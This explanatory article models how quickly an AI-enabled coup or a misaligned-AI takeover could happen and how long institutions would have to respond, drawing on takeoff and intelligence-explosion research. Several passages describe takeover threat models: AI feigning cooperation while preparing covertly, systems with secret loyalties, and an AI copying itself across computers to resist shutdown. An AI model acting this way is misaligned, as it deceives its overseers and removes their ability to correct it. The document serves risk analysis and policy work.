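# How fast people could seize power with AI, how fast a misaligned AI could take over, and how long there would be to respond

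## What is being timed in each scenario

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches and then surpasses human experts at most intellectual work. One worry is power concentration, in which a small group of people might use such AI to gain largely unchecked power over a country or the world. Its most abrupt form is an AI-enabled coup, an illegal seizure of state power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. Another worry is that the AI itself might end up in control. A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and an AI takeover happens when misaligned systems gain control that humans cannot take back.

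In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar pointed out that AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups have almost the same structure. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power. In a takeover, the AI turns out to be misaligned and power-seeking and takes power for itself, while in a coup it takes power for a small group that controls it. The study concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which means AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work.

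The parallel holds because even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. AI that can replace those people removes this obstacle for a general or a chief executive, and equally for a misaligned system acting on its own. The parallel is weaker when it comes to who knows, because at least one person has to intend a coup from the beginning, whereas an AI takeover could begin without any human knowing. A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Forethought considers a coup leader who relies on AI that only appears loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems take power themselves.

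### Three meanings of speed

"How fast could this happen?" can mean three things, and an answer to one of them says little about the others.

The question can be about arrival, meaning how soon the scenario becomes possible. Most published forecasts about advanced AI address this question. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median answer in a large survey of experts was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. They also report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect AI that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years. These dates are judgements, and they don't indicate how long a seizure of power would last, since a coup that first becomes possible in 2045 could still be over in a night.

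"How fast" can also mean how long the seizure takes once a person or an AI system has begun it, or how much of that time outsiders could observe it. A seizure that takes three years but stays hidden until its last week leaves people less time to respond than one that takes two months in plain view.

Nobody has observed either scenario from beginning to end, so any estimate of how long a whole seizure of power would take comes from a model or an assumption. Researchers can measure only parts of the problem, such as the growth of AI performance, the length of past coups, or the time governments took to act in past emergencies.

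### Four moments and the time between them

Both scenarios fit on one timeline with four marks.

| Moment | Seizure by a small group | Takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The group takes its first deliberate step towards unchecked power | The AI takes its first step towards control that nobody intended it to have |
| First visible sign | Evidence appears that someone outside the group could see | Evidence appears that some human could see |
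| Point of no return | Nobody outside the group can reverse the seizure any longer | Humans have no remaining means of regaining control |
| Completion | The group holds largely unchecked power | The AI systems hold control in practice |

"Outsiders" here means everyone who takes no part in the seizure. In an AI takeover, that includes the developer's own staff, who would often be the first people able to notice anything. Completion has to be defined by place as well as date. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions in the world today, so a group that had captured one government might still be far from world power. Forethought thinks a coup in the country with the most advanced AI would shorten that path.

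The response window is the time from the first visible sign to the point of no return. The response delay is the time people take to notice the sign, agree on what it means, decide what to do and do it. With *V* for the date of the first visible sign and *P* for the point of no return:

*response window = P − V*

*response delay = time to notice + time to agree + time to decide + time to act*

An intervention begun after the first sign can work only if the response delay is shorter than the response window. Even then, it may fail if it is the wrong measure. The window opens when outsiders *could* see the sign, so any time the evidence goes unread counts towards the delay. If the point of no return comes before the first sign, there is no window.

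Institutions need some minimum time to respond, even when they mean well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. In the United States, the advisers' meeting that was to clear the way for emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule that the Food and Drug Administration must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Advice from very capable AI might help institutions make better decisions, but the speed of human brains and official schedules would still hold them back. Noticing a problem also takes time. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments of AI would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerged in the late 2020s. If an agency checks only once a year, it can miss a warning sign for up to twelve months.

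A small example shows how the quantities interact. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose that on day 0 the head of an AI company starts deliberately training its systems to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. On day 200 the training records contain an irregularity that an outside auditor could find. By day 260 the systems run so much of the country's military that nobody could dislodge him, and on day 300 he takes power openly. The seizure takes 300 days, but the response window, from day 200 to day 260, is only 60. If the auditor needs 20 days to find the irregularity, the auditor and the government need 30 more to agree on what it means, and the government then needs 15 to decide on a shutdown and 25 to carry it out, the response takes 90 days. The shutdown is complete on day 290, which is 30 days too late.

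Noticing might take only 3 days with standing access to the records, and agreeing might take only 5 if everyone had accepted a definition of tampering beforehand. The delay would then be 48 days, and the shutdown would succeed with 12 days to spare. But if every step of the seizure ran twice as fast, the window would shrink to 30 days and even this improved response would fail. If the irregularity had instead been detectable on day 100 of the original plot, the window would have been 160 days, and even the slower 90-day response would have succeeded.

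The test does not apply to measures already in place when the first sign appears. This is why Forethought advises that protections against coups must exist by the time AI can meaningfully assist with one.

### Takeoff, where the question began

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how long the takeoff would last, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human general intelligence to radical superintelligence. He divided the possible lengths into three ranges, and he chose the boundaries by definition, not from measurements.

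A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People would have adequate time to adapt and respond.

A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. Bostrom expected it to bring geopolitical, social and economic turbulence as individuals and groups competed for advantage. The upheaval might hinder a well-organised response, or it might allow more radical solutions than calmer times would. He imagined digital workers flooding the labour market over several years, and mass protests pressing governments for a guaranteed income. He thought any such relief would be short-lived unless its supporters could build it into permanent power structures. He also thought moderate takeoffs might give small groups opportunities to wield disproportionate influence, so early work on takeoff speed already included the scenario in which people use AI to seize power.

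A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. In the words of *Superintelligence*, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Humanity's fate would depend on preparations made earlier. States could still act before the takeoff began. Bostrom reasoned that intelligence agencies that took the prospect seriously would probably be watching the most promising private projects, and that the host state could nationalise or close one that seemed near success.

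He thought a slow takeoff improbable, while granting that history offers no precedent for the alternatives: the Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution decades to centuries. His argument runs through a simple relation,

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

where optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Effort would grow as a human-level machine attracted money and then began to contribute to its own design. Recalcitrance might fall at the same moment, for instance because a machine that had just learned to read well could absorb a whole library in weeks.

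*Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, found this case weak. It said the most controversial assumption was that if the ratio of effort to resistance is high before the AI does most of the work of improving itself, growth must be explosive or that stage must be close. A participant asked why a machine able to read that fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The objection looks stronger now, because developers train today's language models on vast amounts of text from the start. But it rules out only one source of sudden gains and doesn't address the feedback from AI improving AI.

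*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) distinguishes a hard takeoff, which takes minutes, hours or days, from a soft one, which takes many months or years. The distinction matters to Sarma because a soft takeoff may give people chances to intervene if the first systems have design flaws. If those systems are correctly designed, he adds, a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one. That reassurance does not apply to coups, where the danger comes from an AI that does exactly what its controllers want.

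Takeoff speed and the speed of a seizure of power are different things, and treating them as one causes much confusion. AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for when it has happened are generally ambiguous. A system's influence can also lag behind its ability, because it may be able to do a great deal before anyone lets it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes a fast takeoff from a concentrated one, in which a single actor ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else. Capabilities could rise quickly everywhere at once without any group or system pulling far ahead, and a would-be usurper would then face rivals with similar AI.

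### Why the start and the point of no return are hard to date

In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, power becomes concentrated gradually, with no obvious date for the takeover. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Rivals follow within months. The US government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under a council. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. In 2032 the president proposes to block an Apex merger, but the council's economic models forecast collapse if he does, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control openly, but they have no need to.

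The start might be the breakthrough, the council seats, or the first time an Apex adviser slanted its advice in the company's favour. The point of no return might be the failed attempt to stop the merger, or it might have passed three years earlier, when the council came to rely on Apex's systems. No illegal act marks either point, so this is a case of power concentration without a coup. The signs also become harder to see over time, because news and official briefings increasingly pass through systems that the executives control. Even with the same evidence, a response would take longer to organise in 2035 than in 2030.

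The start of a takeover by misaligned AI is hard to date because the AI may hide its preparations. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, divides Bostrom's takeover story into phases. In the phase before open action, the AI prepares covertly while pretending to cooperate. The point of no return may come even earlier. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo describes a superhuman AI still confined by its makers. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the risk. They will deploy misaligned systems, which could be opposed only with more misaligned AI. Kokotajlo thinks the outcome is settled before any system has made a hostile move, even though the conquest might take years.

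His definition is somewhat wider than the one in the table. It is the day on which people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which can come before there is any seizure to reverse. He also allows that this ability could decline over several years and may already be declining. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* lists deployment, the end of training, and some date years before either as candidates for the point of no return. According to the paper, this point is reasonably likely, though not certain, to come before world economic growth visibly speeds up. If so, someone who waited for the growth figures before acting would be too late to reduce the risk significantly.

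Experts who accept the danger disagree about when loss of control becomes irreversible. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a survey of published expert views, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues find that those who expect humanity to lose control generally think switching on a misaligned superintelligence is already irreversible. If so, the time to respond ends at activation, and only warning signs from before then are useful. This group also includes people who expect humans to hand over control gradually, as organisations delegate decisions to AI systems and grow reluctant to turn them off.

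Part of this disagreement comes from leaving the remedy unstated. In an example from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a laboratory that catches its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, however, might be very difficult to eradicate. A shutdown by the laboratory therefore stops working before a worldwide effort does. In the discussion of *ai timelines and points of no return*, a commenter objects to the idea of a "soft" point of no return, when people could still turn the systems off but governments lack the will, on the grounds that political will comes and goes. The objection is fair if the lapse is temporary, but if the will returns only after the systems can no longer be switched off, the chance to stop them was lost at the soft point. An estimate of the response window is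 hard to interpret unless it specifies the remedy and who would have to carry it out.

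## Estimating how fast AI capability could rise

Bostrom's relation, design effort divided by resistance, has no numbers in it, and researchers have since tried to supply some, mostly by adapting economists' general models of technological progress. Their results matter for both scenarios, because a group or an AI system whose abilities grow tenfold in a month is much harder to respond to than one whose abilities grow tenfold in a year.

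Two earlier approaches are now mainly of historical interest. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Anyone could check this afterwards, but growth figures may come too late to serve as a warning. In 2023 Davidson published a model centred on computing power, or compute, which covered spending on chips, research into better chips and the partial automation of research. Later work, including his own, concentrates on the narrower question of what would happen once AI did all the research at an AI company, even if the company got no more chips.

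### AI that does AI research

AI systems improve when developers use more compute or better software. In this literature, "software" means everything apart from the chips, including algorithms, training data and fine-tuning. Better software either lets each copy of a system run on less compute, so that the same chips can run more copies, or makes each copy more capable. Once AI does the research, both kinds of gain enlarge the research workforce, which then improves the software further. If this loop keeps accelerating progress while the stock of chips stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

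Diminishing returns work against the loop. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy example to show how the two interact. A company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose every doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before.

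| Doubling | Papers needed | AI researchers | Months taken | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 4 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Fourth | 6.75 | 8 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Fifth | 10.1 | 16 | 0.6 | 6.1 |

The work gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling takes 75% of the time of the one before. The total for an endless series of such doublings is finite:

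*total time = first doubling time ÷ (1 − fraction) = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months*

Software must run into some limit, so progress would not become infinite in month eight. But the first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take only seven and a half months.

Now suppose that each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The first still takes two months, but the second takes three and the third four and a half. Ten doublings would take almost 19 years. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle. The two cases look identical until the first doubling is over, so early speed is weak evidence of which one is under way.

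### The returns parameter

Eth and Davidson use one number, *r*, to summarise whether software progress would speed up or slow down. Called the returns to software research, *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At *r* = 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Improvements in capability count too. One that helps research as much as having twice as many copies of the AI counts as a doubling of software.

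In their simple version, the time for each doubling follows from the one before:

*next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)*

To illustrate this, Eth and Davidson assume that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With *r* = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next ones take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If this pattern continued without limit, the whole series of doublings would end after about 80 days. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even this slowing progress would improve software about thirtyfold within a year. Eth and Davidson think that is roughly comparable to the present yearly gain from software and hardware together, and it would come when AI could already do the work of AI researchers. An *r* below one therefore doesn't guarantee that the year would be slow or safe.

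Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any of the work by comparing the growth of human research effort with the gains it produced. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming. Chess programs, logic solvers and linear programming have little in common with today's AI, so the image recognition estimate counts most. Even for image recognition, Epoch used the number of publishing authors as a stand-in for research effort, and it measured how efficiently systems could be trained, not how efficiently they could be run.

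Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to roughly 1 to 4 to account for kinds of progress these data leave out, such as greater capability. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes values above and below the threshold, because the supply of chips grew throughout the period of the data but would not grow in their scenario. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware is fixed and nobody deliberately slows progress, and were hesitant to publish any figure.

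More recent estimates are somewhat higher. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. They describe the data as limited and the modelling as stylised. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea now has support well beyond the small group that developed it. But Davidson is also a co-author, so the agreement between these papers is not independent confirmation.

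### From the first speed-up to the limits of software

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how fast progress would start and when it would end, neither of which can be determined just from knowing that *r* exceeds one. Their scenario begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. They assume that the company's compute stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety. Their estimate depends on four inputs.

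The first jump in speed would be far smaller than 900-fold, because the AIs doing the research would share the same chips for experiments and many would duplicate one another's work. Five human AI researchers guessed that AI progress overall would be 2 to 20 times faster, with an average that corresponds to about 10 times for software alone. Their guesses for the separate sources of the gain add up to about 28 times. A simple growth model gives 15 times. Forethought chose a more cautious median of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because less capable AI may have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

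Next comes the value of *r*. Forethought starts with the 1.4 from image recognition and adjusts it five times:

- It doubles the figure to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable systems.
- It raises this to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.
- It lowers it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- It lowers it again to 1.7, because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that only work on ever larger hardware.
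- It subtracts 0.5 for the returns that software research will probably have lost by 2030, leaving 1.2.

Only the starting estimate of 1.4 comes from data. Together, the adjustments to it matter more than its distance from the threshold, and several are guesses.

The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. Forethought estimates that a person's learning up to adulthood takes roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations, and assumes that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take about 10^28. AI would then need to become 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought puts this gap at two to six factors of ten. It then estimates how far learning could improve beyond the human brain, for instance through better teaching material, which it thinks could make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient. These gains total 4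 to 14 further factors of ten, but Forethought lowers the top to 10 because the high end seemed extreme and some gains might be counted twice. In recent years, the effective compute behind leading AI systems, which combines raw compute with software efficiency, has grown about tenfold a year, so the 6 to 16 factors of ten in total correspond to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

The last input, *p*, describes how much adding researchers helps when they all work at once. At the median value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%.

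| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Researchers' guesses and a simple growth model |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Image-recognition data with five adjustments |
| Distance to limits, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning, and guesswork |
| Benefit of parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed |

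The doubling times then follow a modified rule:

*next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))*

Forethought assumes that software has lately been doubling every three months. With a median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. At the median values of *r* and *p*, the second is only about 3% shorter. Because of duplicated work, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last when *r* = 3, compared with 63% in Eth and Davidson's simpler version. The value of *r* also falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so any acceleration eventually turns into a slowdown.

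To deal with the uncertainty, Forethought ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input from its range, runs the model, and records the result. The share of runs with a given outcome serves as its probability.

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

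Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. It concludes that AI progress over a year could easily average more than three times its recent pace and might average more than ten times that pace, but would not average thirty times without a major new paradigm.

The one-year odds depend heavily on guesses about the initial speed-up, which has received less study than *r*. A rough check shows this. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so software alone would have to advance six times as fast as it recently has to produce three years of progress in one, and twenty times as fast to produce ten. Forethought gives equal weight to equal ratios (a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32), so the initial speed-up has about a 60% chance of exceeding six and about a 17% chance of exceeding twenty. If the pace jumped on the first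 day and then stayed level, the one-year odds would therefore be almost the same as the model's. The model's feedback mainly affects how sudden the progress is. A level pace would give only about a 21% chance of three years' progress within four months, roughly half the modelled figure.

AI went from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, to ChatGPT in three years. Six years of progress at the recent pace would mean a millionfold increase in effective compute. By one estimate that Forethought cites, this could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast as a human. That change could take less than a year, and it would give a company, a government or a misaligned system a workforce unlike any organisation has had.

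### How much the figures can bear

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Forethought writes, "We don't put much faith in the specific numbers," and treats at most one significant figure as meaningful. The model leaves out how AI would make its discoveries and assumes that capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has in the past.

Some readers thought these warnings too weak, and complained in online comments that forty pages of equations, growth theory and simulation gave a false air of rigour to inputs nobody knows. One questioned the estimate that learning algorithms might become 3 to 30 times better than the brain's, asking why the figure could not be 300 or three million. Davidson replied that the model is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several directions. He conceded that this estimate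 was especially poorly grounded, and added further qualifications.

An explicit model lets critics change one assumption and see how the results change, which a verbal argument would not allow. When Davidson raised the ceiling on progress beyond the brain from 10 to 16 factors of ten, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The extreme outcomes therefore depend heavily on the least certain input. The percentages follow from the modellers' judgements, not from observed frequencies.

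The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), relied less on returns to research and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI's help. It then shortened that time to account for AI assistance. The group estimated that software progress would be about 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder, and 417 times as fast with AI researchers as good as the best human, available in large numbers and running at high speed. If AI made the work 50 times as fast, for example, a step that would take people ten years would take about ten weeks. The method depends most on judging how much human work separates one milestone from the next, and there is no historical data series that shows this. Forethought's model assigns about a 20% probability to an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*, so that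 forecast falls towards the fast end of the model's range.

### Whether research labour can replace chips

The most serious technical objection is that AIs doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If a company had a million brilliant researchers but no more compute than before to test their ideas, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists express this through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below one, the scarce input limits what the plentiful one can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that because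 chips had become much cheaper relative to researchers, the companies' response would show how readily they swap one for the other.

Whitfill and Wu's first specification gave 2.58, meaning that labour can easily replace compute. In the second, they assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest current training runs. On that assumption, experiments have become more expensive even as chips got cheaper, because those runs have grown so much. This specification gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that labour can't replace experiments at all. A software intelligence explosion is plausible under the first result, but under the second it would require new ideas to become easier to find as software improves, even with no growth in the research workforce, which they consider fairly implausible.

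The data are too limited to show which specification is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every observation, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Forethought's model uses an elasticity of exactly one, which lies between the two estimates. If the true value is near zero, the odds it gives are much too high.

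Eth and Davidson offer several replies. First, more efficient software lets a fixed set of chips run more experiments. This helps only if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to keep up with the frontier, the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change, because the same efficiency gains also make frontier systems larger in effective terms. Second, researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate does not change the conditions for an explosion. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large systems from small ones, which is conceivable for systems that keep getting more capable, but nobody has shown it. Third, research could shift towards methods that need little compute, such as better prompts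 and better tools around existing models. How far such methods could go on their own is unknown.

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed. The missing information is whether useful experiments must get larger as frontier models do, and how companies divide their budgets between staff, experiments and AI that does research. Most of this information exists only inside the companies.

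### Training runs and tasks only humans can do

A new AI system takes time to train, however good the ideas behind it. Leading training runs last about three months, and if every generation needed a run that long, progress could not double every few days. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the run to a third of its length and still train a system with ten times as much effective compute. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long as the one before, they would fit into eight months.

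In that case, the bottleneck would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Davidson estimated that it could lengthen the time from full automation to superhuman AI by a factor of one to three. When Forethought added retraining to its simulation, the chance of three years' progress in one year stayed at about 57%. But that variant assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, and Eth and Davidson admit that *r* might not stay above one if software gains also had to be used to shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds would help. A delay of some months may still matter a great deal to anyone trying to respond.

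Another possibility is that AI takes over most research tasks while a few remain for people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, so a surplus of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. It separates gains in efficiency, which provide more AI research from the same chips, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. The parameter *r* puts both kinds of gain on one scale, but a million extra copies may add little if they all wait for the same human decision. The model omits shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a full assessment would have to include.

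Data could also slow progress, and would affect some abilities more than others. In mathematics and programming, a system can produce its own attempts and check them quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from "broad" ones that matter in the wider economy. An AI could become vastly better at speeding up its own training without improving as much at running an army or persuading a parliament. Estimates of a software intelligence explosion are therefore only indirect evidence of how quickly AI would acquire the skills needed to take power.

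### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The models above start with full automation, but AI already speeds up AI research, and the loop could become self-sustaining before the last human researcher is redundant. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate if every outside input, including human labour and training compute, stopped growing. In their basic model, the answer depends on two effects of better algorithms:

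*direct effect on finding further improvements + effect through more capable AI > 1*

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of improvement that follows from a 1% gain in algorithms. In most industries the direct effect is well below one, because ideas get harder to find, so the second term has to make up the difference for progress to accelerate. The second term multiplies how much algorithmic gains raise AI capability by how much that capability speeds up research, so a weak effect at either step is enough to stop the acceleration.

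Cunningham and colleagues made a tentative calibration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines AI systems' results on many tests. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from engineers at AI companies imply that each point has raised it by about 9% since AI agents that write code arrived. By this rough estimate, the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but it has been getting stronger. Both figures depend on a simplified model and on engineers' impressions of their own productivity, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

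Outsiders might not notice when AI research becomes self-amplifying. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a research system can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplification. Improvements that companies share can make the industry self-amplifying even when no single company is. Tracking how quickly new models improve would therefore not be enough to detect self-amplification. Someone would have to measure how much each generation contributes to the next, which requires data from inside the companies.

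### Chips, factories and robots

Better software can make AI better at planning and hacking, but it does not by itself produce drones, robots or weapons. Taking and holding power may require physical force, so how fast industry can produce these also matters. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops that are slower than AI improving its own software. AI could design better chips, which would run better AI. With the help of robots, AI could also build and operate chip factories and the mines that supply those factories.

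| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new system, much less for later improvements | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip design and technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, many months to print enough chips | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten on Earth |

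The slower feedback loops, through chip technology and production, are more likely to accelerate than the software loop. In the past, each doubling of research effort on hardware produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, a much better return than most estimates for software. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so diminishing returns hardly arise unless raw materials run short. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% when production is added. These percentages are their judgements and leave aside human obstacles such as regulation or war. An explosion that fails for lack of compute could therefore resume years later, once AI has helped to make more of it.

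Doubling times are harder to estimate. Sales of AI chips by Nvidia, the leading designer, have doubled about every 12 months, and Davidson and colleagues use this as a proxy for growth in the chip stock. On that basis, making as many chips of a new design as already exist would take about a year, though this is approximate because sales also depend on prices. A company could be quicker if it needed new chips only for its largest training runs. Davidson and colleagues give no initial doubling time for factories and robots together, noting only that a new chip plant takes years to build, but they think the full industrial loop could eventually double in months or less.

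Davidson and colleagues suggest that, at the theoretical extreme, effective compute might double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as it has recently. They present this as a bound on what is conceivable, not a forecast. For software, they argue that developers can test some improvements within a day. For production, they point to fruit flies, whose population, brains included, can double in days. Fruit flies show that physical systems can copy computing devices quickly, but a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and nobody knows how to build a chip factory that reproduces itself.

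AI capability could plausibly rise in three ways. In a gradual rise, advances in software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress by themselves, so progress starts at about the pace of the early 2020s and picks up as industry expands. In a bumpy rise, software improves a thousandfold and then stalls until hardware catches up. In a rapid rise, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens chip-making delays enough that progress never noticeably pauses. In the gradual and bumpy cases, AI far beyond human experts arrives only after long delays and much visible construction.

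None of these scenarios is as fast as Bostrom's fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff that fast very unlikely, because compute is limited and training takes months. They note that a leading model of takeoff gives a duration of months even with very aggressive assumptions. A takeoff lasting months could still bring changes faster than most governments are used to handling.

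The route also affects who gains power. A software explosion needs only existing chips and algorithms, so the company with the most chips and the best starting software, probably a US company, could pull far ahead of everyone else. Once progress depends on better chips, suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence over it. Expanding the whole industrial base would involve many more companies and countries. Davidson and colleagues expect China and the Gulf states to play a larger part in that expansion because they can build quickly.

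## Checking the estimates against measured progress

If the feedback from AI to AI research is strong, progress should already be speeding up, because AI already does some of that research. Tests of publicly released systems show fast progress at a fairly steady pace since 2024. Data from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that the company's pace of progress roughly doubled after October 2025, and that by October 2026 AI was probably the main reason. Anyone can examine the public tests, but Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence for the doubling.

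### How long a task AI can complete

Many forecasts of takeoff speed rely on the "time horizon", a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times to estimate how long each task takes an expert. AI agents attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Its 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

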